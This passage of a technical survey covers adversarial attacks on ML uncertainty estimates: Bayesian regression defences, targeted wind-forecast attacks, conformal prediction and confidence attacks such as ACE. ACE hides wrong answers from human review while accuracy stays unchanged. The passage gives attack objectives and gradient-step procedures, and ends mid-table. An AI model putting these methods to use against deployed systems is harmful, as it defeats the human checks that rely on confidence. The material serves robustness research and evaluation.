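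It also matters which data the attacker alters. The bound covers a limited change to the received data, and Wang and Sahay exclude an attacker who manipulates the covariance estimates directly. Their own direction-finding attacks nevertheless alter the pair of covariance matrices that the network receives. If the test used unaltered matrices, its steady accuracy under attack would only be its accuracy on clean signals. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, the perturbation is added to the covariance input, and ESPRIT still makes large errors even though it doesn't use a neural network. ESPRIT is fast enough to serve as a check, taking 0.62 milliseconds per estimate on their computer, compared with 0.40 for the network and 14.06 for T-ADD. But a receiver that used ESPRIT to overrule the network on those attacked inputs would often have replaced one wrong bearing with another.

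## Regression models that state their uncertainty

The direction-finding networks picked an angle from a grid, so they could attach a probability to it. A model that predicts a number directly, such as a house price or a wind farm's output, has no classes to assign probabilities to. It can instead predict a distribution, usually described by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, or give an interval that should contain the true value with a stated probability. A normal distribution is easy to convert to an interval and back, because 90% of its probability lies between $\mu-1.645\sigma$ and $\mu+1.645\sigma$. A small standard deviation, or spread, corresponds to a classifier's high confidence.

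### The cost of a wrong spread

RMSE depends only on the mean, so it is blind to the spread. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on both. For a normal distribution, the NLL of one prediction is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \tfrac12\ln\left(2\pi\sigma^2\right) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The fraction is the squared error measured in units of the spread, so it becomes very large if the model is wrong and confident. The logarithm grows with the spread, which stops a model from getting a good score by claiming to know nothing. Here is the same error of 2 with three different spreads:

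| Error | Spread | Logarithm | Fraction | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 8.00 | 8.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.00 | 0.03 | 3.03 |

The RMSE is 2 in every row. The NLL is lowest when the spread equals the error, and a spread that is four times too small raises it far more than one that is four times too large.

In regression the NLL can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1. It also depends on the unit of measurement, so an NLL of 2 on one dataset can't be compared with an NLL of 2 on another. A useful reference point is the best NLL that a model could reach with a single spread for all its predictions. That spread is the RMSE itself, and it gives

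$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\mathrm{ref}} = 1.42 + \ln(\mathrm{RMSE}).$$

An NLL far above this value means the spread is wrong, regardless of the size of the errors. A model can get below this value if its spread is larger on the inputs where its errors are larger.

### Attacks on a predicted distribution

A Bayesian model is a natural test case because it explicitly calculates the spread of its predictions. Training produces a probability distribution over the parameters instead of one best setting, and the model averages its predictions over that distribution. The spread includes both the noise in the data and the remaining uncertainty about the parameters. Later experiments showed that this doesn't guarantee resistance to attack, although some researchers had hoped it would make Bayesian models naturally resistant.

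Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, give the attacker two possible goals. One is to move a single summary of the prediction, such as its mean, towards a chosen value. The other is to pull the entire predicted distribution towards a distribution $\pi_A$ of the attacker's choice:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x',\mathcal D)\right).$$

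Here $\pi(y\mid x',\mathcal D)$ is the model's prediction for the altered input $x'$ after training on the data $\mathcal D$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. Minimising it amounts to minimising the model's average NLL on outcomes drawn from $\pi_A$. The attacker therefore looks for the input that makes outcomes from $\pi_A$ as likely as possible under the model, and can give $\pi_A$ a false mean, a false spread or both.

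The attack needs gradients, which for a Bayesian model can usually only be estimated from random samples of its parameters. For the whole-distribution attack, the gradient contains a ratio of two averages, and estimating this ratio from a few samples introduces bias. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by combining estimates from sample sets of different sizes.

One of their test models helps to explain why the spread may give no warning of an attack. It is a linear regression on simulated data, where $y = -x_0 + 2x_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and they use 700 observations for training. The predicted mean at $x$ is $x^\top\mu_n$ and the predicted variance is

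$$x^\top\Lambda_n^{-1}x + 1,$$

where $\mu_n$ contains the estimated coefficients and $\Lambda_n^{-1}$ the remaining uncertainty about them. After 700 observations this uncertainty is only about 1/700 in every direction. Suppose an attacker moves an input by a distance of 1 along the steepest direction, so that it ends up at a distance of 2 from the origin. The mean moves by $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx 2.24$. The variance at the new point is $4/700+1\approx 1.006$, so the spread is still practically 1.

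If the attacker does this to every input and always pushes the prediction upwards, the RMSE rises from 1 to $\sqrt{1+5}\approx 2.45$ and the average NLL from 1.42 to about 3.9. If the predicted spread matched the new errors, the NLL would be only 2.31. The spread stays too narrow because the model has learned the coefficients very precisely and the attacked inputs look ordinary.

### Steady errors and a spread that is far too small

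*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) treats the attacker's behaviour as another unknown and describes it with a probability distribution $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$, called the adversarial channel. The channel turns a clean input $x$ into the input $x'$ that the model receives. It depends on the model's parameters $\theta$ because an attacker may know them.

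Their proactive defences use the channel during training. They replace the likelihood of each training example by its average over possible attacks,

$$p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x_i,\theta)}\left[p(y_i\mid x',\theta)\right].$$

If the channel always returns the worst input and training returns a single best $\theta$, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. In the version called MIX, the channel mixes random noise with one-step attacks on several losses. In NN50, a second neural network learns to generate harmful perturbations while the main model trains, and half of the training inputs stay clean.

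The reactive defences leave training alone and try to undo the attack when an input arrives. They treat points from the training set as candidates for the clean input:

$$p(y\mid x')\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_{si}\,p(y\mid x_i,\theta_s),\qquad w_{si}=\frac{p(x'\mid x_i,\theta_s)}{\sum_k p(x'\mid x_k,\theta_s)}.$$

Each $\theta_s$ is a sample of the model's parameters, and the weight $w_{si}$ is high if the channel would likely turn training point $x_i$ into $x'$. This defence is called offPure. A related defence, onPure, also gives more influence to parameter samples that better explain the received input. By default, both use 5 parameter samples and 100 randomly chosen training points.

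Arce and colleagues tested the defences on small Bayesian neural networks with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon=2$. Their PGD attack takes 50 steps to increase the error. An entropy attack instead increases the entropy of the prediction, which for a normal distribution means a larger spread. PGD+ takes 25 steps of each kind. These are the results for the California housing data, where AT is adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs:

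| Model | RMSE, clean | RMSE, PGD | RMSE, PGD+ | NLL, clean | NLL, PGD | NLL, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.76 | −0.15 | 1.96 | 4.96 |
| AT | 0.31 | 1.69 | 3.82 | 0.44 | 3.67 | 14.01 |
| MIX | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 1.73 | 2.36 |
| NN50 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| onPure | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2.11 | 2.34 | 2.75 |
| offPure | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 9.73 | 10.20 | 11.90 |

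Under PGD+, the strongest attack in the table, offPure has the joint lowest RMSE, hardly changed from its clean value. But its NLL is worse than that of every model except AT, at 11.90 compared with a reference value of 0.62 for an RMSE of 0.45. Under PGD, its NLL is 10.20. If offPure gave every prediction the same spread, that spread would have to be about 0.09, a fifth of the typical error, to produce this score. (A spread above 10,000 would also produce it, but is hardly plausible with errors this small.) So offPure gives a narrow range around its estimate, and the true value usually falls outside it.

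This problem was already present on clean data, where offPure has an NLL of 9.73. PGD adds only 0.47 to that, compared with 2.11 for the undefended model. A report therefore has to give the absolute values as well as the change under attack, because the change alone would make offPure look robust on both metrics.

Comparing models by RMSE and by NLL can lead to opposite conclusions. Under PGD, AT's RMSE is almost four times offPure's, but its NLL is only about a third of offPure's. MIX has larger errors under PGD than the undefended model but a slightly better NLL. NN50 is the only model that does well on both measures. Its spread closely matches its errors, with an NLL of 0.56 under PGD against a reference value of 0.53 at its RMSE. The tradeoff is lower accuracy on clean data, where its RMSE is 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the undefended model.

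On the other two regression datasets, models with similar RMSEs also have very different NLLs. On the wine quality dataset, onPure and offPure have RMSEs of 1.11 and 1.15 under PGD, a difference few users would notice, but their NLLs are 1.35 and 7.04. On the building energy efficiency dataset, offPure's RMSE stays between 2.85 and 3.18 in all tests, while its NLL ranges from 30.52 to 39.66. Under PGD on that dataset, MIX has almost the same RMSE as offPure (2.93 compared with 2.98), but its NLL is 3.33.

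The formula for the reactive defences suggests that their errors are so steady because the network only makes predictions for real training points. An attacker can change the weights of those points but can't feed the network an input of their own. Accuracy suffers because the nearest of 100 training points may not be very close to the input. Replacing the input may also explain some of the overconfidence, since each prediction's spread suits a training point and leaves out the uncertainty added by the replacement. It can't explain all of it, because onPure replaces inputs in the same way and has a much lower NLL.

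onPure's RMSE may also hold steady partly because the attacks are weak. Under a single-step attack, it is 0.42, slightly lower than on clean data. Arce and colleagues call their attacks white-box but do not describe how the gradients pass through the search for a clean input. If the attacks ignored that search, an attack that accounted for it might cause larger errors. AT's results also call for caution, because its RMSE under PGD on the housing data is four times that of the undefended model. On the wine data, AT more than halves the undefended model's RMSE, so the housing result looks more like a problem with that experiment than a general property of adversarial training.

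The entropy attack is designed to make the model less certain, not to increase its error, yet it raises the undefended model's RMSE on the housing data from 0.20 to 0.45, slightly more than PGD does. Probably the easiest way to make the model less certain is to move the input away from the training data, where the predicted mean is also less accurate. An attack on one metric can therefore damage another, and the loss function does not always show which attack will increase the error most.

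### Forecasts that follow the attacker's plan

RMSE and NLL both compare the prediction with what happened, but an attacker may want to produce a particular wrong prediction. For example, someone who wants to profit from the electricity market could try to make a grid operator expect falling wind power, and would gain little from a forecast that was badly wrong in some other way.

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, therefore distinguished attacks on regression models by their goal. An untargeted attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible. A semi-targeted attack does so while keeping the forecast within a chosen band, for example to avoid suspicion, and a targeted attack pulls it towards a specific series of values $y_{adv}$. If the target happens to lie near the truth, a targeted attack can succeed completely with only a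 modest rise in RMSE. It can also fail to reach its target and still ruin the forecast. To capture both, they defined two scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is robust:

$$\mathrm{PRS}=\min\left(e^{\,1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y_{adv},\,y)}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y,\,y)}},\,1\right),\qquad \mathrm{DRS}=\min\left(e^{\,1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y,\,y_{adv})}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y_{adv},\,y_{adv})}},\,1\right).$$

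Here $\hat y$ is the original forecast and $\hat y_{adv}$ the forecast under attack. (In practice they add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The performance robustness score, PRS, falls as the forecast moves away from the truth. The deformation robustness score, DRS, falls as the forecast moves closer to the attacker's target. The total adversarial robustness score, TARS, is their harmonic mean in its basic form,

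$$\mathrm{TARS}=\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{PRS}\cdot\mathrm{DRS}}{\mathrm{PRS}+\mathrm{DRS}},$$

which is low if either score is low. A further parameter can give one of them more weight.

Suppose a wind farm produces 50% of its capacity for eight hours, the original forecast is 55% throughout, and the attacker wants the forecast to be 62%. Attack A moves the forecast to 60%, and attack B moves it to 40%.

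| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE against the truth | 10% | 10% |
| RMSE against the attacker's target | 2% | 22% |
| PRS | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| DRS | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| TARS | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The RMSE against the truth doubled in both cases, so PRS is $e^{1-2}\approx 0.37$. Attack A shrank the distance to the target from 7 points to 2, so its DRS is $e^{1-3.5}\approx 0.08$. Attack B pushed the forecast away from the target, so it failed completely from the attacker's point of view.

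Heinrich and colleagues tested a convolutional network that forecasts wind power for the whole of Germany from maps of predicted wind speed. The attacker could change each wind speed by about 0.5 metres per second, which according to the power curve of a common turbine should never change the output by more than 10% of capacity. An untargeted PGD attack raised the network's RMSE from 5.24% of capacity to 46.18%. The forecasts must therefore have moved by at least 41 points on average, several times what the physics allows. The targeted attacks gave these scores:

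| Attacker's target | PRS | DRS | TARS | TARS after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing output | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Decreasing output | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Constant output | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Zigzag | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

Of the four attacks, the zigzag brought the forecast closest to what the attacker wanted. Heinrich and colleagues included this target to test how arbitrarily the forecasts could be changed. By PRS alone it looks like the least harmful attack, so a benchmark that ignored the attacker's target would have ranked it wrongly.

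TARS again hides some of this. When the attacker tried to keep the forecast in a band of low output, the network had a PRS of 0.12, a DRS of 0.59 and a TARS of 0.10. This attack greatly reduced accuracy but often missed the band, whereas the zigzag attack hit its target with less damage to accuracy. Both attacks gave a TARS close to zero, so the two component scores are more useful to a defender than TARS.

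The scores are also relative, and an attack can do less relative damage to a forecast that is already poor. Under the untargeted attack, a different network, which forecasts the output of individual Australian wind farms, had a PRS of 0.79 and an RMSE of 15.30%. The German network had a PRS of 0.82 and an RMSE of 7.77% after adversarial training. The PRS values are nearly equal, but the Australian network's error is about twice as large. That doesn't necessarily make it the worse network, because predicting one farm is harder than predicting a country, but PRS can't replace the RMSE from which it is calculated.

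In the 2025 attacks by Arce and colleagues, the target is a whole distribution, including its spread, rather than a series of values. The DRS could cover such targets too, because Heinrich and colleagues allow any non-negative measure of distance in place of RMSE, and the KL divergence is one. The NLL would not work because it can be negative. The tests of the Bayesian defences don't score predictions against an attacker's target. They use RMSE and NLL against the truth, so they show how much worse the predictions became but not whether an attacker could choose what the model predicts.

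### Coverage and size

An interval can be checked more directly than a spread, by measuring its coverage, which is the share of cases where it contains the true value. Conformal prediction constructs intervals, or sets of class labels, with guaranteed coverage and without assuming a normal distribution.

In the split version, the tester sets aside calibration examples that the model has not trained on and records the model's absolute error on each. For 90% coverage with 99 examples, the half-width $Q$ is the 90th smallest error, and every new prediction gets the interval $\hat y\pm Q$. The coverage guarantee holds if the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that their order carries no information. Its error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

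An attacker who alters only the new input breaks this condition. In the linear model above, the clean errors have a standard deviation of 1, so $Q$ is about 1.645. If the attacker shifts every prediction upwards by 2.24, the coverage falls from 90% to about 28%. An attacker who knew the true values and pushed each prediction further from its true value would reduce the coverage to zero, because every error would exceed 2.24, which is larger than $Q$.

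The defender can restore 90% coverage against the upward shift by increasing the half-width to 3.52. But the intervals are then more than twice as wide, and the predictions are as wrong as before. An interval from minus infinity to infinity would have 100% coverage under any attack. Unlike the NLL, which penalizes a larger spread through its logarithm term, coverage does not penalize wide intervals, so it needs to be reported together with interval width.

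Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, measured both quantities, though for image classifiers and not for regression. Their procedure gives each label $y$ the score $1-f_y(x)$, where $f_y(x)$ is the model's probability for that label, and finds the threshold $Q$ from the scores of the true labels in the calibration data. The prediction set is then

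$$C(x)=\{\,y : 1-f_y(x)\le Q\,\}.$$

Since the test inputs may be under attack, they attack the calibration inputs as well. This makes the true labels less probable under the model, which raises $Q$ and enlarges the sets. If the calibration attack matches the real one, the calibration and test examples are exchangeable again and coverage returns to its target. All their attacks are single gradient steps under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which they also use for adversarial training.

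The table has their results for a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers. The target was 90%, and the calibration and test attacks both had a strength of 8/255. TinyImageNet is an image dataset with 200 classes, twice as many as CIFAR-100.

| Attack strength in training | CIFAR-100 coverage | Average set size | TinyImageNet coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
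| None | 91.1% | 70.5 | 89.8% | 160.2 |
| 4/255 | 90.0% | 17.1 | 90.2% | 137.3 |
| 8/255 | 89.7% | 4.9 | 91.2% | 177.6 |
| 12/255 | 91.4% | 3.1 | 89.7% | 135.8 |
| 16/255 | 90.8% | 3.5 | 90.5% | 133.5 |

Coverage in every row is within about one and a half points of the target, so coverage alone can't distinguish the models. On CIFAR-100, the model trained on clean images reaches the target by listing 70 of the 100 possible labels, while the one trained at 12/255 lists only three.

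A program that ignores the image can reach 91.2% coverage on TinyImageNet by listing an average of 91.2% of the labels at random, or about 182. The transformer trained at 8/255 lists 178. Its sets meet the coverage target but contain almost no information about the image. Adversarial training has also made them larger than the sets of the model trained on clean images, which contain 160 labels.

The tester can also raise coverage by calibrating with a stronger attack. For the CIFAR-100 model trained on clean images, increasing the calibration strength from 8/255 to 16/255 raised coverage under a test attack of 10/255 from 89.3% to 93.7%, and the average set grew from 70.6 labels to 79.7. However, the tester has to guess how strong the attacker will be. With calibration at 8/255, the same model's coverage was 96.0% under a test attack of 2/255 and 86.4% under one of 14/255, although the set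 size barely changed.

The very small sets deserve some suspicion. For the CIFAR-100 model trained at 12/255 and calibrated at 8/255, strengthening the test attack from 2/255 to 14/255 raised coverage from 82.6% to 92.7% and shrank the average set from 3.9 labels to 2.9. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding coverage rose from 70.7% to 92.0%. This contradicts the theory of Qian and Xing, in which a stronger test attack should reduce coverage. A likely explanation is that the single-step attack uses the true label to calculate its perturbation, and a model trained on many such perturbations learns to recognise the label from them, which a real attacker would not help it do.

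The CIFAR-100 model trained at 4/255 loses coverage over the same range of test attacks, as expected, falling from 93.2% to 84.6%. Its reduction from 70.5 labels to 17.1 is therefore the more believable estimate of what adversarial training achieved, though a repeat of the experiment with a multi-step attack could change that.

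## Attacks that change confidence and leave the answers alone

An attacker can give a Bayesian regression model's prediction a false spread. The same idea goes further with a classifier, because the predicted label stays the same as long as its score remains the highest. That label's probability can be barely above the next one's or close to 1, and an attacker can move the confidence anywhere in between without changing the accuracy.

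### Confidence in the wrong order

Many systems use confidence to decide which cases a person should check. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduces an attack on these systems called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). ACE lowers confidence in every correctly classified input by moving it towards the decision boundary, and raises confidence in every misclassified input by moving it away from the boundary. No input crosses the boundary, so no predicted label changes.

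Suppose a system classifies four images and refers the least confident of them to a person:

| Image | Answer | Confidence before the attack | Confidence after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 78% |
| 3 | right | 80% | 72% |
| 4 | wrong | 55% | 90% |

Before the attack, the system refers image 4, the person corrects it, and all four final answers are right. After the attack, the system refers image 3, which needed no correction, and accepts its wrong answer on image 4. Referring more cases hardly helps, because the system would now refer image 4 last. Accuracy is 75% and average confidence is 80% in both columns, so a monitor that compared only these two averages would not detect the attack.

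ACE takes a single gradient step. If $\kappa(x)$ is the model's confidence in its own label for $x$, the attacked input is

$$\tilde x = \begin{cases} x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x\kappa(x) & \text{if the label is right,}\\ x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x\kappa(x) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

If the step changes the label, the attacker halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times in the experiments. If every try changes the label, the attacker leaves the image unchanged. A white-box attacker uses the model's own gradient. A black-box attacker computes the gradient on a group of other models and uses only the target model's label.

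The attacker also has to know which answers are right, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge as a weakness. The attacker could use a second accurate model to estimate the right answers. Some attackers may not need them. For example, someone who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

### How far the order can be reversed

Galil and El-Yaniv measure the damage with the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). "Coverage" here means the share of cases that the system answers itself, which has nothing to do with the coverage of an interval. The tester sorts the $N$ predictions from most to least confident, computes the error rate among the first $n$, and averages over every possible cut-off:

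$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\text{number of wrong answers among the } n \text{ most confident}}{n}.$$

For the four images this is $(0+0+0+\tfrac14)/4\approx 0.06$ before the attack and $(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14)/4\approx 0.52$ after it.

AURC also depends on how many answers are wrong, so it needs reference points. Let $e$ be the overall error rate. If confidence carries no information, the error rate is about $e$ at every cut-off, and so is the AURC. In the worst order, all the wrong answers come first. The error rate is then 1 until the system answers a share $e$ of the cases, and $e/c$ at any larger share $c$, which gives

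$$\mathrm{AURC}_{\max}=e+\int_e^1\frac{e}{c}\,dc=e\,(1-\ln e).$$

The same calculation for a perfect order gives $e+(1-e)\ln(1-e)$. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its accuracy is 77.67%, so its AURC would be 0.027 with a perfect order, 0.223 with a random one and 0.558 with the worst one. These are the measured values:

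| Attack | Budget | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.069 |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 0.185 |
| Black-box | 0.05 | 0.301 |
| White-box | 0.0005 | 0.292 |
| White-box | 0.005 | 0.553 |

The strongest attack comes within 0.005 of the worst mathematically possible ranking of answers by confidence. The model's accuracy is still 77.67%, but almost all of its 20% most confident answers are wrong.

The white-box attack with a budget of 0.0005 already leaves the confidence scores less useful than random numbers. That budget is about an eighth of one step on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale. Saving the image as an 8-bit file would round the change away, so an attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the system had decoded the file. The budget of 0.005 is slightly more than one step, which makes it a more practical threat.

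Other ways of estimating confidence were not much more robust. With a white-box budget of 0.0005, an ensemble that averages the outputs of five ResNet-50 networks had an AURC of 0.155, compared with 0.269 for a single network, but with a budget of 0.005 the values were 0.523 and 0.555. SelectiveNet has a separate output trained to decide whether the network should answer. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, answers 77.8% of the inputs, and ACE raised the error rate among these from 0.67% to 8.29%. The network's predictions are wrong for 6.46% of all inputs, so the error rate could reach at most $6.46/0.778\approx 8.30\%$, which means that SelectiveNet accepted nearly all of the wrong predictions under attack.

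The attack that achieved this targeted the softmax confidence, although the selector made the decisions. Attacking the selector directly gave a slightly lower error rate, 7.72%. On Bayesian regression, the less direct attack (the entropy attack) also did more damage.

ACE works on inputs that belong to one of the model's classes. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) covers inputs that belong to none of them, such as a photograph of a letter given to a model that recognises only digits. A good model has low confidence in such an input, so the system rejects it. The attack uses PGD to make the model more confident in whichever label already has the highest probability. Every label is wrong for these inputs, so the attacker needs no true labels, and Zeng and colleagues measure, instead of accuracy, the share of inputs that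 the system still rejects.

### Four calibration attacks

ACE aims at the order of the confidence scores. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, aim at their level, and try to create the largest possible mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Two of their four attacks are the building blocks for the others. Let $k$ be the label that the model gives to the clean input $x$. The underconfidence attack minimises the lead of that label over its closest rival, and the overconfidence attack minimises the probability left for all the other labels:

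$$\mathcal M_{\text{under}}=p_k(\tilde x)-\max_{j\ne k}p_j(\tilde x),\qquad \mathcal M_{\text{over}}=1-p_k(\tilde x),$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde x-x\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_j p_j(\tilde x)=k .$$

The last condition keeps the label fixed, whether or not it is correct. The maximum miscalibration attack applies the underconfidence attack to inputs the model gets right and the overconfidence attack to inputs it gets wrong, as ACE does. The random confidence attack picks a random target confidence between $1/K$ and 1 for each input, where $K$ is the number of classes, and pushes the model's confidence towards it. The resulting scores look more ordinary than the extreme ones from the other attacks, but they no longer indicate how likely the prediction is to be correct.

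There is a limit to how high these attacks can push the ECE. Let $q$ be the accuracy, $c_r$ the average confidence in right answers and $c_w$ the average confidence in wrong ones. A right answer with confidence $c$ misses its outcome by $1-c$, and a wrong one by $c$. Within a group, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out but never add to each other, so the ECE can't exceed the average miss:

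$$\mathrm{ECE}\ \le\ q\,(1-c_r)+(1-q)\,c_w .$$

The largest of $K$ probabilities that add up to 1 is at least $1/K$, and no probability exceeds 1. Putting in $c_r=1/K$ and $c_w=1$ gives

$$\mathrm{ECE}\ \le\ q\left(1-\frac1K\right)+(1-q)=1-\frac qK .$$

The maximum miscalibration attack would reach this value if it succeeded completely, because right and wrong answers would fall into separate groups and their calibration errors would not cancel. The limit is 0.55 for a two-class model with 90% accuracy and 0.991 for a 100-class model with 88.1% accuracy, so a model can be almost completely miscalibrated even when most of its answers are right.

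In their main experiments, Obadinma and colleagues built on Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes to an image. Their version keeps a change only if it improves the objective and leaves the label alone. They attacked 500 test images per dataset, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 attempts per image, and averaged over three training runs. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, gave these results on CIFAR-100, with an accuracy of 88.1% in every row:

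| Attack | Average confidence | ECE | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | – |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 43 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 | 42 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 | 43 |

The maximum miscalibration attack multiplies the ECE by almost twelve, usually with a few dozen queries per image. But it looks milder than the underconfidence attack when measured by average confidence, because the overconfident errors raise the average.

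The published averages also show what happened to the errors. Since the average confidence is $C=q\,c_r+(1-q)\,c_w$, the inequality above can be solved for $c_w$:

$$c_w\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{ECE}+C-q}{2(1-q)}=\frac{0.606+0.502-0.881}{2\times 0.119}\approx 0.95 .$$

After the attack, the model's average confidence was about 95% or more in its wrong answers and at most about 44% in its right ones.

The ECE of 0.606 is still well below 0.991, which Obadinma and colleagues attribute to the limited number of attempts. The underconfidence objective probably contributes too. It reaches its minimum when two labels tie at 50% each, so the attacker gains nothing by lowering both towards 1%.

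Lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it. When the ResNet-50 started at about 90% confidence, the attacker needed 8.5 queries on average to lower that confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. The softmax function is part of the reason. The two attacks ended at roughly 78% and 99%, and going from 90% to 99% requires a change in the raw scores about two and a half times as large as going from 90% to 78%.

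A white-box version based on PGD did less damage on CIFAR-100 than the black-box version, with an ECE of 0.187 under maximum miscalibration. Obadinma and colleagues believe this is because the attack must keep the label fixed, so it has to discard the most effective gradient steps, which tend to change the label. Knowing the model's gradients can't make an attacker weaker, since a white-box attacker can always run the black-box method. A tester who had used only the PGD version would have underestimated the possible miscalibration by a factor of three.

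The approach also works on data other than images. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks to graph neural networks, which classify nodes in a graph, such as users or documents. The attacker can alter links in the graph to change the model's confidence in its classification of a node, without changing the node's own features.

### When the attack lowers the calibration error

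On some models the overconfidence attack reduces the ECE. In the following results ViT is a vision transformer, Caltech-101 is a set of object photographs, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs:

| Model and data | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 93.6% → 99.2% | 0.035 → 0.028 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 88.2% → 97.4% | 0.064 → 0.043 |
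| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 92.2% → 97.6% | 0.040 → 0.029 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 91.6% → 99.6% | 0.052 → 0.124 |

Before the attack, the ResNet-50 on Caltech-101 was underconfident by 3.0 points on average. Afterwards it was overconfident by 2.6 points. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it fell slightly, by 0.007, when a tester would have expected a clear rise. The variation between training runs was about 0.003. The drop in ECE for the ViT on CIFAR-100 was larger.

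An attack that raises confidence can lower the ECE when the model is highly accurate. If it raises every confidence to 100%, the ECE becomes exactly the error rate, $1-q$, so the attack lowers the ECE of any model whose clean ECE was higher than that. On Caltech-101 the error rate is 3.4%, so even 100% confidence on every input would give an ECE of only 3.4%. The ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 has a higher error rate, 11.9%, and its ECE more than doubled.

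The change on Caltech-101 clearly leaves users worse off, because underconfidence in right answers only leads to some unnecessary checks, while overconfidence in wrong answers means that nobody checks them. The attacked ResNet-50 has an average confidence of at least 76% in its wrong answers, by the bound $(C-q)/(1-q)$ from the direction-finding results. The clean averages imply no such minimum.

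ECE can also stay low because accuracy falls along with confidence. Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of a ResNet-50 and a ViT and tested this ensemble on images from a white-box underconfidence attack on the ViT. The ensemble's average confidence fell from 92.0% to 63.7%, while its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. Their results don't include the ensemble's accuracy, but ECE is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and average confidence, so accuracy must have been at least 89% before the attack and at most 69% after it. If the published figures are right, the attack changed many of the ensemble's answers, which was possible because the attack only had to preserve the ViT's labels.

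A metric for the order of the confidence scores would separate some of these cases. Two options are AURC and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Whatever the model's accuracy, AUC is 100% if the order is perfect and 50% if confidence is uninformative. For the four images in the example, ACE lowers AUC from 100% to 0%. ECE can be zero even when confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A program that gave all four images a confidence of 75% would have an ECE of zero and an AUC of 50%.

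AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it misses changes in their level. If an attacker raised the original confidences of the four images to 99.9%, 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.1%, the wrong answer would still come last and the AUC would still be 100%. A system that refers the least confident quarter of its cases would work as before, but one that refers everything below 90% would refer nothing. To catch this, a tester has to count the errors with confidence above the system's own threshold.

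Neither of the two image studies measured both calibration and the ranking of predictions by confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv report the AURC, the NLL and the Brier score, but not the ECE. Obadinma and colleagues report the ECE and a related calibration error but no measure of the ranking, so their results don't show whether the overconfidence attack on Caltech-101 preserved or destroyed it.

### Detectors and defences

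A defender could try to recognise attacked images before relying on the confidence. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors that look for unusual patterns inside the network. One estimates how the internal features are distributed around their nearest neighbours (LID), another measures the distance from the typical features of each class (Mahalanobis), and the third analyses the frequencies in the feature maps (SpectralDefense). The table gives the AUC for telling attacked images from clean ones, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and black-box attacks:

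| Detector | Ordinary Square Attack | Maximum miscalibration | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 90.1% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
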